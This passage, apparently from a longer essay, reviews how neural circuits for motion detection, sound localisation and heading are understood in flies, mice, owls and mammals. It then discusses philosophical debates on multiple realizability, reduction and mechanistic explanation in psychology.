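The theory required two inputs from neighbouring points, and a wiring diagram published in 2013 seemed to show them. Two cell types, Mi1 and Tm3, supplied most of the synapses onto T4. Their fields of view were slightly offset, and in about 70 percent of cases the offset lined up with T4's preferred direction.

In *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection*, Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017) made a better reconstruction and could not reproduce the offset. The reconstructed volume was too small to rule it out, but the earlier interpretation had other problems. Mi1 responds only about 15 milliseconds later than Tm3. If that were the filter's time constant, the formula above would put the best response at about 11 stripe pairs per second, whereas T4 cells respond best at about 1. The two cells also responded in the wrong order for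 Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector, and since both seem to excite T4, neither could supply Barlow and Levick's veto. Takemura and colleagues concluded that it was "difficult to uphold" the claim that this offset was the core of the detector.

They also found many more synapses from other cells. The earlier map had traced only one column densely and had missed most of these synapses, which lie towards the edges of T4's branches.

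| Part of T4's branches | Main inputs | Effect on T4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips, on the side where preferred motion arrives | Mi9 | Inhibits; slow |
| Middle | Mi1 and Tm3 | Excites; fast |
| Base | Mi4, C3 and CT1 | Inhibits; Mi4 and CT1 are slow |

T4 therefore compares three points in a row. Haag and colleagues, whose experiments Borst and colleagues describe, showed what the third point is for. They used a telescope to aim light at neighbouring columns one after the other while imaging T4. On the side where preferred motion arrives, the first flash amplified the response to the second, as Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector requires. On the opposite side, it suppressed the response, as Barlow and Levick's does. Roughly,

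T4 response = (delayed first point × middle point) / (1 + delayed last point)

Both theories were right about part of the cell, and neither had predicted the combination.

The subtraction also turned out to be in a different place. In the 1956 model, it corrects a detector that responds to motion in both directions, but T4 and T5 already respond very little to null motion. The fly subtracts later, through inhibitory neurons that connect opposing layers of T4 and T5 outputs to the tangential cells. When researchers silenced these neurons, the tangential cells could no longer distinguish motion in a single direction from patterns that contain opposite directions, such as the expanding scene a fly sees as it moves forward. The subtraction apparently helps the fly recognise its own movements.

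### How one cell multiplies

Multiplication is easy to write into a model, but a neuron must carry it out using ion channels. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* (2018) used a model to propose a mechanism, based on what was known about T4's inputs and their transmitters. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) tested that mechanism by recording from T4 and five of its input types in living flies.

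Mi9 is active in the dark and releases glutamate, which opens chloride channels in T4. The open channels act as a short circuit, so excitation has little effect on T4's voltage. A bright edge moving in T4's preferred direction first reaches the point where Mi9 detects light, and this silences Mi9. The short circuit disappears just as excitation arrives from Mi1 and Tm3.

A simplified version of Groschner and colleagues' equation shows why this resembles multiplication. Measure voltage from rest, and suppose that excitation pulls T4 towards 50 millivolts while inhibition and leakage pull it towards 0. If e and i are the strengths of excitation and inhibition, and leakage has a strength of 0.5,

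voltage = 50 × e / (e + i + 0.5)

Let e be 0.5 when Mi1 and Tm3 are active, and i be 1 when Mi9 is active.

| Mi9 | Mi1 and Tm3 | Voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Silent | 0 |
| Silent | Silent | 0 |
| Active | Active | 12.5 |
| Silent | Active | 25 |

Silencing Mi9 has no effect alone but doubles the effect of excitation. A true product would be 0 in the third row, so the paper calls the operation "multiplication-like".

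The evidence for this mechanism had been mixed. Borst and colleagues noted in 2019 that silencing Mi9 cells did not reduce how much flies turned in response to moving bright edges. But the mechanism also predicts that T4's electrical resistance rises just before its voltage does, and Groschner and colleagues observed this directly. The resistance rose to about 147 percent of its initial value, and it rose only for bright edges moving in the preferred direction. When they silenced the gene for the glutamate-gated channel, the resistance peak disappeared and T4 became less selective for direction. An edge moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction produced 90 percent of the full response, compared with 73 percent in normal cells. Flies with the gene silenced in both T4 and T5 could not keep a dark bar in front of them as they walked.

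This explanation is unusually complete because it links a type of ion channel to an animal's steering. But it doesn't cover T5, which lacks this channel on the branches that receive its inputs and must do its part of the computation by another mechanism.

Anatomists could infer a T4 cell's preferred direction of motion from the direction of its branches only after physiologists' recordings had linked the two. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* (Zhao, Gruntman and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed hundreds of T4 cells and used this link to infer their preferred directions across the visual field. It found that these directions vary from place to place mainly because of how the facets of the eye are arranged.

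### Direction selectivity in the retina

Some ganglion cells in the mammalian retina fire for motion in one direction. Barlow and Levick suspected that inhibition cancels the response to motion in the opposite, or null, direction. Later work traced most of this inhibition to starburst amacrine cells, whose branches radiate from the cell body and respond best to motion away from it. Starburst cells also inhibit a ganglion cell more strongly if they lie on its null side, the side that null motion reaches first. The stronger inhibition could come from more synapses or from stronger ones, and studies with light microscopes had disagreed about the anatomy.

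In 2011, Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk, in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, settled the question by recording activity and wiring in the same piece of mouse retina. They first imaged 634 cells while showing the retina moving bars, and found 25 direction-selective ganglion cells of the type they wanted. They needed this step because a cell's shape doesn't reveal its preferred direction. They then mapped the tissue with an electron microscope and traced 6 of the ganglion cells and 24 starburst cells. Of the 831 synapses between them, 524 came from starburst cells on the null side and 41 from cells on the preferred side.

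The direction of the individual branch mattered more than the position of the cell. Most of the synapses came from branches that pointed roughly in the ganglion cell's null direction. Such a branch is most active when something moves outward along it, which is when the ganglion cell should not fire. Motion the other way leaves the branch less active, so the ganglion cell can fire.

Briggman and colleagues also found 2,650 places where a starburst branch touched a ganglion cell without forming a synapse. When they counted these touches together with the synapses, the preference for branches aligned with the null direction disappeared. A researcher who assumed that touching cells are connected would therefore have missed this preference.

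The wiring supported Barlow and Levick's idea of inhibition but showed that part of the computation happens in an earlier cell, since the inhibition is already direction-selective when it reaches the ganglion cell. This left open how a starburst branch detects direction. *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (2014) reported that one type of input cell tends to connect near the starburst cell's body, and a faster type farther out. Outward motion would trigger the slow input first and the fast one second, so their effects would coincide. This is again a delay followed by a comparison, but within a single branch.

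This account is incomplete. *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses* (Hanson, Sethuramanujam et al., 2019) reports that ganglion cells remained direction-selective when starburst branches were made to respond equally to all directions. Starburst cells release both an inhibitory and an excitatory transmitter, and a difference in their timing provides a second mechanism, which normally works alongside the branches' own selectivity. From this experiment alone, an investigator might have concluded that the branches' selectivity was irrelevant.

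The excitatory signals are also hard to explain from the wiring. According to *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system*, about 90 percent of the large starburst contacts come from the null side, yet stimulating a starburst cell on any side excites the ganglion cell.

### Sound localisation in owls and mammals

A sound from the left reaches the left ear less than a thousandth of a second before the right, and animals use this difference to locate the source. The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit for measuring it in *A Place Theory of Sound Localization* (1948). In his circuit, nerve fibres from the two ears run in opposite directions along a row of neurons, and each neuron responds most strongly when signals from both ears arrive together. Longer fibres delay their signals more, so each neuron is tuned to a different time difference between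 the ears.

Suppose that five neurons receive the left ear's signal after delays of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 microseconds, and the right ear's after 200, 150, 100, 50 and 0. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the signals meet at the fourth neuron, because

0 + 150 = 100 + 50

The position of the most active neuron then gives the direction of the sound.

Jeffress had no recordings from such cells, but Carr and Konishi (1990) found a circuit very much like the one he proposed in the barn owl, which can catch prey in the dark by hearing alone. In *A circuit for detection of interaural time differences in the brain stem of the barn owl*, they reported that fibres from the two ears enter a brainstem nucleus from opposite sides, that their delays grow steadily with distance, and that the neurons there respond best when signals from both ears arrive together.

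Mammals may use a different circuit, though they also have neurons tuned to the gap between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. *A neural code for low-frequency sound localization in mammals* (McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer, 2001) found that many of these neurons in guinea pigs respond best to gaps longer than the animal's head can produce. Such neurons would be useless for marking positions on Jeffress's map. But their responses change steeply over the range of gaps that occur naturally, so the brain could locate a sound by comparing the overall activity of two broadly tuned groups, one on each side.

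Brand, Behrend and colleagues (2002), in *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding*, blocked inhibition onto these cells in gerbils, and the cells' preferred time differences shifted towards zero. This shift is hard to explain if fixed fibre lengths set the preferences. Researchers still argue about how mammals produce the delays and read out the result, but the evidence against a simple copy of the owl's map is strong. Owls and mammals perform the same task using the same physical cue, and a single neuron's tuning curve would look similar in both.

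### A compass in the fly's brain

Many animals can keep track of their heading in the dark by monitoring their own turns. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* traces the standard theory of how neurons might do this, the ring attractor, to modelling work by Skaggs, Zhang and others. Imagine neurons arranged in a ring, each standing for one heading. Neighbours excite one another, and all of them inhibit the rest of the ring. Activity then gathers into a single "bump", which can rest anywhere on the ring and so remember any heading. In simplified form, the input to neuron i is

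a xᵢ + r xᵢ₋₁ + l xᵢ₊₁ − b × (total activity)

where x is activity and a, r, l and b are the strengths of the connections. If r equals l, the bump stays where it is. If turning makes r larger than l, each neuron passes more activity to the next one up, and the bump moves round. The ring needn't be visible in the anatomy, since only the pattern of connections matters.

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) imaged fly neurons that project to the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how they held the fly's head still and let the fly walk on a floating ball, whose rotation moved the scene on a surrounding screen. The neurons divide the ring into 16 wedges, and a bump of activity about five or six wedges wide moved around the ring as the fly turned. If the whole ring represents a full circle, a quarter turn should shift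 the bump by four wedges. In darkness, the bump persisted and still followed the fly's turns, as the theory requires of a memory.

*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identified a possible cause of the bump's movement, which observing the movement alone doesn't reveal. A second population of neurons carries signals about turning and connects back to the ring in a way that can push the bump round. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* models these cells as linking each compass neuron to its neighbours on both sides, with another cell type supplying the inhibition. The terms r and l in the equation therefore correspond to particular cells, which the theory had not specified.

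Many models of the Drosophila central complex had assumed that two neurons were connected if their branches overlapped under a light microscope. This was risky, because many touching cells in the retina have no synapse. In *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) tested 70 pairs of cell types by activating one and imaging the other. They found many inputs to the region but only a few output channels. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) then mapped all of the region's neurons at the level of single synapses in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*.

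The map mostly added detail to the compass circuit, which researchers already understood well. It revealed more about the neighbouring fan-shaped body, where much less was known. Hulse and colleagues found repeated connection patterns there that could convert the fly's heading into its direction of travel, or store the direction of a goal. The commentary *Mapping the fly's 'brain in the brain'* pointed out that many of these proposals needed confirmation from recordings.

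### How much came from the bottom up

Most of these circuits had a theory before anyone examined the right cells, but in the best-known discovery about the visual cortex, the observation came first. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from neurons in the cat's visual cortex while showing the animal spots on glass slides, with little success. One neuron began to fire as they put a slide into the projector, and they realised that it was responding to the faint moving line cast by the edge of the glass. They went on to find many cells that each respond best to lines at a particular angle. Only after that they suggested a mechanism, in which a cortical cell collects inputs from cells whose fields of view lie along a line.

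Hubel and Wiesel worked from the bottom up in the sense that they had no theory of orientation detectors to guide them. But they knew that the cells belonged to the visual system, and they could change the image and immediately see how the cells responded. Jonas and Kording, by contrast, tried to infer a processor's function from recordings made under arbitrary conditions, while it started up games.

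The other cases also include findings that began with the cells. Researchers learned from the cells, not from the behaviour of beetles, that T4 compares three points and multiplies by switching off a short circuit. They found the second mechanism in the retina through experiments that disrupted the first. But in each case they already knew that the circuit detects motion and could choose stimuli that distinguished between mechanisms. Researchers had catalogued the fly's visual neurons by shape for decades without learning which of them detect motion. Similarly, in Lappalainen and colleagues' models, the fly's wiring predicted direction selectivity poorly until the team trained the models on a motion task.

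A theory can also lead researchers to read too much into the data. Mi1 and Tm3 looked like the two arms of a motion detector partly because a famous model had two arms, and researchers corrected this mistake with more detailed data. The owl's delay lines encouraged the search for a similar map in mammals, which recordings from another species showed to be a mistake as well.

The fan-shaped body is the strongest case for learning function from wiring, because its wiring suggested specific computations when researchers understood the region poorly. One of these computations has since gained direct support. *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) reports recordings of a signal there that follows the direction a fly travels, even when the fly moves sideways and so faces a different direction. The circuit represents each vector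 as a wave of activity across a row of neurons, where the wave's height represents the vector's length and its position represents the vector's direction. Adding two such waves gives the wave for the vector sum. The wiring helped the researchers explain this calculation, but they also needed the recordings, the existing theory of the compass and the idea that a navigating animal would have to add vectors.

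## Multiple realizability and the case for and against reduction

Owls and mammals both locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, but they apparently use different circuits to do so. If so, this ability is multiply realizable, meaning that different physical kinds can implement the same functional kind. A kind is a grouping that scientists use to state laws, such as acids in chemistry or electrons in physics. Since the 1960s, many philosophers have argued that psychological kinds are multiply realizable and that psychology therefore can't be reduced to neuroscience. The claim that we can ignore a brain's neurons when studying what it computes is separate and needs its own argument.

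### Hunger in an octopus

Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, a paper from 1967, asks whether pain is a brain state. He treats this as a scientific question, not one about the meanings of words. People can tell that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, yet temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Pain could similarly turn out to be a physical-chemical state of the brain. Putnam thinks it won't, roughly for these reasons:

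1. If every psychological state is a brain state, each one corresponds to a single physical-chemical state in every creature that can be in it.
2. Mammals and octopuses can both be hungry.
3. Hunger very probably corresponds to different physical-chemical states in mammals and octopuses.
4. So it is very probably false that every psychological state is a brain state.

One exception is enough, so hunger would suffice even if pain turned out to be the same brain state in every species. But premise 3 was a conjecture, because nobody had compared the brain states behind hunger in mammals and octopuses. Putnam admits that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which are nearly identical although they evolved from different kinds of cell. He also considers defining "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single brain state, but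 dismisses this as ad hoc without saying what is wrong with it.

He himself proposes that pain is a functional state. He describes an organism with a table that gives, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of its next state and its movements. For example, a damage signal might move a creature from state A to state B and make it pull away with probability 0.9. The table defines A and B only by such transitions, so neurons, chips or even a soul could implement them. To feel pain, a creature must also have preferences, learn from experience and have sensors for damage. It also cannot have parts that meet these conditions on their own, which rules out a swarm of bees.

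Putnam expects such descriptions to apply across species because people already use behaviour to decide whether an animal is thirsty. He acknowledges that some of the similarity therefore comes from how people identify the states.

### Bridge laws and money

Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives a simple example of a reduction. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they add something sour. A chemist can derive this by identifying baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide:

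NaHCO₃ + H⁺ → Na⁺ + H₂O + CO₂

The identifications are bridge laws, which connect the vocabulary of one science to that of another. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, sets out the general form. Suppose a psychological law says that state S₁ leads to state S₂. Reducing it to neuroscience requires two neural kinds, N₁ and N₂, and three further laws:

S₁ ↔ N₁

S₂ ↔ N₂

N₁ → N₂

The double arrow means that wherever one state occurs, so does the other. Fodor argues that psychology is unlikely to reduce in this way:

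1. Psychology reduces to neuroscience only if a bridge law connects each psychological kind to a single neural kind.
2. A psychological kind probably corresponds to many different neural states, and to electronic states in some possible machines.
3. A list of very different states joined by "or" is not a kind, so it can't appear in a law.
4. So psychology probably doesn't reduce to neuroscience.

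Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. Physics applies to every payment, but some payments involve strings of shells, and others involve banknotes or signed cheques. They share a role in exchange, but a physical description of them all would be an enormous list with nothing to unite it. A bridge law connecting payments to physics would also have to cover every form of money that people could ever invent.

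The argument depends heavily on premise 3. Fodor supports it by combining two laws, that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates and that friction causes heat. The result, "either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat", doesn't seem to be a third law. He concedes that one can reject the premise, but one would then need some other account of what a kind is.

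None of this requires anything non-physical. Fodor accepts that each psychological event may be some neural event, a view he calls token physicalism, and denies only that each type of psychological event must match one type of neural event. He also thinks his account explains why psychological laws have exceptions when the laws of physics presumably don't. If one of the many physical states behind S₁ doesn't cause any of the states behind S₂, the psychological law fails in that case, and a lower-level science can explain why. The ten-transistor full adder is an exception of this sort. It drives later stages poorly because of its transistors, which the definition of addition gives no reason to expect.

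### Is pain like jade?

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) accepted that psychological kinds might be multiply realizable and argued that this would undermine psychology as an independent science. He compared pain with jade, which is a name for two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. If millions of green jade samples all turned out to be jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about the color of nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore combines two laws, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

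According to Kim, the same problem affects pain if different physical states realize it in humans, reptiles and Martians. Suppose psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This happens because of how human brains work, so the finding gives no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim adds the principle that a particular pain has its effects through the physical state that realizes it. Scientists classify things by what they can cause, so pains with different physical causes and effects belong to different kinds.

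But if the physical states are alike within a species, reduction succeeds one species at a time. The bridge law that anyone in a certain neural state is in pain can be true of humans even if it is false of octopuses. Human psychology would then reduce to human neuroscience. Millikan concludes that the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots would have to be separate sciences. Kim accepts much the same conclusion, writing that psychology "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science".

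Fodor replied in a 1997 paper that pain need not be like jade. Nobody has found laws about jade beyond those about its two minerals, whereas psychology does seem to have laws that hold across different physical systems. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, reports that Fodor allows a list of states joined by "or" to appear in a bridge law only if the list also appears in laws at its own level. This test makes the dispute an empirical one about which generalisations hold, but it doesn't explain why different mechanisms should ever obey the same law. Fodor was left asking "why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, adds that Fodor wavers over whether psychology's autonomy is a fact about the world or about what people can know.

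The adder provides at least part of an answer to Fodor's question. The proof that a chain of full adders adds relies only on an equation that every column satisfies, whatever the column is made of. Unlike the evidence about green jadeite, the proof therefore extends to new cases, including adders made of materials that nobody has tried yet. Kim's principle about causes can still be true, because each adder's output comes entirely from its own parts, even though very different parts can satisfy the same equation.

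Sensory neuroscience has examples on both sides. Hassenstein and Reichardt's formula, which came from experiments on beetles, also predicted the responses of cells in flies, because it follows from delaying and multiplying signals, regardless of the mechanism that delays them. However, the owl's map of sound delays proved a poor guide to mammals, the kind of failure the jade example illustrates. Whether a finding extends to another system depends on whether it follows from the shared function or from one way of implementing it, and nobody can tell which from the function's name.

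Sober gives another reason to think that multiply realizable kinds can be useful to science. Fitness, an organism's expected success in surviving and reproducing, depends on very different physical traits in different species, yet biologists have well-confirmed models of how it drives evolution. He thinks equally well-confirmed models are harder to find in cognitive science. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, also denies that multiple realizability disqualifies psychological kinds from science.

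### A square peg and a round hole

Suppose two sciences do describe the same event. Putnam argued in 1975 that the lower-level explanation is often the worse one. In his example, which Sober retells, a board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole with 1-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides passes through the square hole but not the round one. A little geometry explains why. The diagonal of the peg's face is

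15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches

which is too long for the round hole. Putnam's argument is roughly this:

1. The sizes and shapes of the peg and holes explain why the peg passes through only one of them.
2. A description of every particle would include a mass of detail that doesn't matter, because other particles in the same arrangement of shapes would give the same result.
3. An explanation is better if it is more general.
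4. So the explanation by size and shape is better than the one by particles.

Sober rejects premise 3. He agrees that higher-level explanations are often broader, but lower-level ones are often deeper, and he knows of no objective rule for ranking breadth against depth. A description of the particles may include more detail than Putnam wants, but the extra detail doesn't stop it from being an explanation. Sober also points out that the peg's size can't change while its particles stay as they are, so holding the particles fixed can't show that they are causally irrelevant.

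His example of smoking makes the value of depth clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cigarettes contain one of two harmful ingredients. Forty percent of smokers inhale the first, which gives them a 20 percent risk of lung cancer, and the others inhale the second, which gives them a 5 percent risk. The risk for smokers as a whole is

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11

The claim that smoking carries an 11 percent risk is true of the whole population, but it is off by almost half for the first group and by more than double for the second. If the ingredients cause different tumours, a doctor may need to know which one a patient inhaled to choose a treatment.

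The question being asked often settles the choice between breadth and depth, so Sober goes too far in concluding that the choice is a matter of taste. Measuring pegs is enough to find out which ones will fit, but explaining why a wooden peg jams in wet weather requires looking at how wood absorbs water. The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* bases the autonomy of sciences on a similar idea, that explanations identify what makes a difference to an outcome. Different sciences can then explain different things without any dispute over whether their kinds are identical.

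He also doubts that Fodor's lists of states joined by "or" are as useless as Fodor thinks. "Water boils above 100 °C" covers 101 degrees, 102 degrees and so on, and it is still a law. If neuroscientists could explain why each physical version of S₁ leads to some version of S₂, they would have explained why the psychological law is true. The list would explain the cases on it, though it would be less helpful than the column equation for a new case.

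### Which differences count?

The debate so far has mostly taken multiple realizability for granted. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), Bechtel and Mundale questioned it by looking at how neuroscientists work. Researchers study vision in monkeys to learn about vision in people, and they use both anatomy and function to identify corresponding brain areas. These practices would make little sense if similar abilities usually had unrelated neural causes.

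Bechtel and Mundale think that philosophers see the same psychological state in very different brains because they compare psychological states coarsely and brain states finely. Hunger looks the same in an octopus and a person if it means only wanting food. But if "the same brain state" means agreement down to the last synapse, even two people never share one. The mismatch may disappear when both kinds of state are compared at the same level of detail. In a fine comparison, human and octopus hunger differ in what sets them off and what they lead to, and in a coarse one, the brains of two hungry people have a lot in common.

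Bechtel and Mundale's criticism of Putnam's example is fair, and it applies fairly well to sound localisation. Owls and mammals perform the same task if it is described coarsely, but at that level their neural mechanisms are also similar, because both have brainstem cells that compare signals from the two ears. The mechanisms differ in detail, and perhaps the steps of the computation do too. But someone who can always adjust the level of detail until the descriptions of task and mechanism match will never find a counterexample, so the criticism needs some independent way to choose that level.

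In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro proposed that two things are different realizations of a function only if they perform it in different ways. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not qualify, and neither do a steel one and an aluminium one if both are rigid enough and work in the same way. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings and a toothed rack do qualify, because they pull the cork by different means. By this rule, replacing a person's neurons with chips that reproduce the relevant signals may not create a new realization of the person's mind. Shapiro therefore denied that multiple realization is widespread, and Rosenberg's *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001) examines Shapiro's attempt to protect biology and psychology from the consequences.

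Polger and Shapiro (2016) later turned this into a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book*. Two things must belong to the same kind in one science and to different kinds in another. The features that separate them must be among those that let them do the shared job. The physical difference must also do more than explain a difference in how they do that job. If one person remembers slightly better than another because their brains differ slightly, that counts only as individual variation.

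| What one compares | What they share | How they differ | Different realizations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical adder circuits, one with larger transistors | Both add | Size of the parts | No |
| The five-gate adder and the majority-gate adder | Both add | The second uses the carry to find the sum | Yes |
| The fly's T4 and T5 cells | Both detect the direction of motion | T5 lacks the channel that T4 uses to multiply | Probably |
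| The pyloric circuits of two crabs | Both produce the same rhythm | Amounts of each current | Disputed |

T4 and T5 are a better example of multiple realizability than the octopus because researchers have compared the cells directly. The cells are neighbours in one brain and perform almost the same function, so neither distant evolution nor a vague description of the task explains their difference in mechanism. The example is still modest, because detecting motion isn't a psychological state like belief or pain, and T5's mechanism may be more like T4's than it now seems.

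### Is degeneracy multiple realizability?

Crabs produce the same rhythm with very different conductances, which at first looks like the evidence Putnam needed. These differences are also harder for Kim to accommodate than hypothetical Martians, because they occur within a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more radical possibility, in which one nervous system realizes the same mental kind in different physical states at different times. If a neuron can keep its firing pattern while its conductances change over the animal's life, a bridge law for one species, or even one animal, would need a list of states joined by "or".

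Kim replies that neuroscientists succeed partly because members of a species are fairly similar, which he calls a fortunate fact that could have been otherwise. Even if everyone's brain were different, he argues, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own brain, though it might not be worth the trouble to work out how. This defends his metaphysical position, but a separate reduction for each animal would have little of the generality that people want from a science.

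The case against counting degeneracy as multiple realization is that the crabs all use the same method. In each crab, the same pacemaker inhibits the same followers, which fire on the rebound. Only the amounts differ, so by Shapiro's rule the crabs are more like corkscrews with thicker and thinner handles. A neuroscientist would say that the crabs have the same circuit, so there is one neural kind as well as one functional kind.

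The variation may not need a long list either. When two neurons' contributions only have to add up to a fixed total, infinitely many pairs of values work, but a single equation describes them all, just as "above 100 °C" describes infinitely many temperatures. Such variation does not threaten reduction. Describing Golowasch and colleagues' model neurons does require an "or", because a neuron can fire one spike per burst through having too little sodium current or too little potassium current. But the description is still short, and each half of it explains the result.

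On balance, degeneracy is good evidence that the same function can arise from parts with different values, but weak evidence that it can arise from fundamentally different mechanisms. Supporting the stronger claim would require animals that rely on different processes, not just different amounts of the same ones. Even the crabs' unequal reliance on the current I<sub>h</sub> could be a difference of degree.

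### Molecules and memory

John Bickle defends a much stronger form of reduction. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003), he argues that neuroscientists have already reduced parts of psychology to molecular biology without the bridge laws that Fodor described. His main example is memory consolidation, in which a short-lived memory becomes a lasting one. In sea slugs, flies and mice, this depends on a chain of reactions that activates CREB, a protein that switches on genes. Cells use the products of these genes to make longer-lasting changes at synapses. Mice with too little CREB can learn a task and remember it briefly, but have largely forgotten it a day later.

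These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that distant species must have unrelated mechanisms for memory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, memory is probably multiply realizable and water is not. If Bickle is right about consolidation, the multiple realizability of memory is less obvious than it seems, at least for animals. A computer's memory doesn't use CREB, but the two sides disagree about whether it belongs to the same psychological kind as a mouse's.

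Bickle goes further and says that once the molecular explanation is complete, the psychological one is useful only as a guide to research. This is less convincing. CREB helps to explain why a memory lasts, but not why a mouse avoids one place rather than another, which depends on which synapses changed and what those neurons respond to. The same reactions also take place in cells that have nothing to do with memory, just as the same kind of transistor in the 6502 can hold a bit or operate a bus. The experimenters also needed a behavioural test to find out that the mice had forgotten.

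### Different kinds, useful data

Fodor and Putnam make the metaphysical claim that a psychological kind is not identical to any physical kind. A separate, methodological claim is that researchers don't need low-level data to discover what a system computes. Someone could accept the metaphysical claim because of Fodor's example of money and Putnam's example of octopuses, and assume that this also justifies the methodological claim.

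A function can be multiply realizable and still be recoverable from low-level data. Very different circuits can add, so being an adder is not identical to being any particular kind of circuit. Yet engineers can find an adder in the netlist of an unfamiliar chip and prove that it adds. If the chip is unlabelled and nobody can run it, low-level data may be all they have.

Part of the confusion is about the direction of inference. When many mechanisms can produce the same function, knowing the function doesn't tell you the mechanism. Sober notes that the relation is many-to-one, so each complete lower-level state goes with a single higher-level one, and an investigator who has a full description of a mechanism doesn't face the same ambiguity. The investigator may face other difficulties that multiple realizability doesn't cause, such as deciding whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0. The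 description may also have to include the system's surroundings. Sober mentions theories on which what a person believes depends partly on things outside the person's skin.

Even if a high-level property is identical to a low-level one, people don't necessarily need low-level data to study it. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, but people built thermometers and measured boiling points long before anyone could study molecules.

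Fodor says that the point of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences, such as psychology and economics. He expects that heterogeneous mechanisms will still need explaining, each separately. He gives a reason to doubt bottom-up analysis that doesn't depend on multiple realizability. Even if brains were on the outside, he writes, "we wouldn't know what to look for", because nobody has the theory needed to sort neural events into psychological kinds. Jonas and Kording had a similar problem with a chip, even though they could see every transistor.

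Multiple realizability can even increase the need for low-level data. If all animals located sounds in the same way, recordings from owls would be enough. Since they may not, researchers also have to record from gerbils and guinea pigs. They can't infer how each species locates a sound from its ability to turn towards it.

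## Whether psychological explanations must become mechanisms

Psychologists explained many abilities before anyone could record from the neurons involved. Some philosophers think these explanations can be complete as they stand. Others see them as unfinished descriptions of the brain, which neuroscientists will complete by finding the parts. Which view is right affects whether brain data can settle psychological questions and whether researchers should collect that data before or after analysing behaviour.

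### Explaining a capacity by simpler ones

In a 1983 book, the philosopher Robert Cummins described a common method in psychology that he called functional analysis. It explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities and stating how they work together. A child can do long division, for example, because she can copy numbers, multiply and so on, in the right order. As Weiskopf (2011) points out in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, these are all capacities of the whole child, so the analysis doesn't say which part of her brain does what. The analysis can still be wrong. Cummins requires independent evidence for each simpler capacity, and a child who divides correctly but can't multiply must be using another method.

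Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s are a more revealing example. Participants saw a short list of numbers, waited, and then saw a test number. They pulled one of two levers to indicate whether it had been on the list. We can divide this ability into encoding the test number, comparing it with the remembered ones, deciding and responding. But this division does not specify whether people stop comparing when they find a match or always check the whole list.

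Suppose each comparison takes c milliseconds, the other steps take a, and the list has n numbers. If the test number wasn't on the list, both methods take a + cn. If it was, and every position is equally likely, the average times are

stopping at a match: a + c(n + 1)/2

checking the whole list: a + cn

If each comparison takes 40 milliseconds, someone who checks a list of five numbers and stops at a match would answer "yes" 80 milliseconds faster than "no" on average. Sternberg found that the two answers took equally long, and concluded that people unconsciously check the whole list even after finding a match.

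This conclusion assumes that people compare one number at a time. If they compared all the numbers at once, dividing a fixed amount of effort equally among them, every comparison would finish after cn milliseconds, so "yes" and "no" would again take equally long. These response times can't distinguish the two methods, but recordings of the comparisons themselves might.

### Functional analyses as sketches

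In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, meaning incomplete descriptions of mechanisms. A mechanism is an organised set of parts whose activities produce something. "Compare" in the analysis of Sternberg's task would be a placeholder for something neurons do. Once researchers add the missing parts, the analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about the paper, Piccinini concludes that psychological explanation is not autonomous from neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

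A sketch can be well supported by evidence. Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, explains that turning a merely possible explanation into an accepted one takes testing, while completing a sketch means adding detail to the model. Piccinini and Craver could therefore accept everything Sternberg concluded and still call his explanation incomplete.

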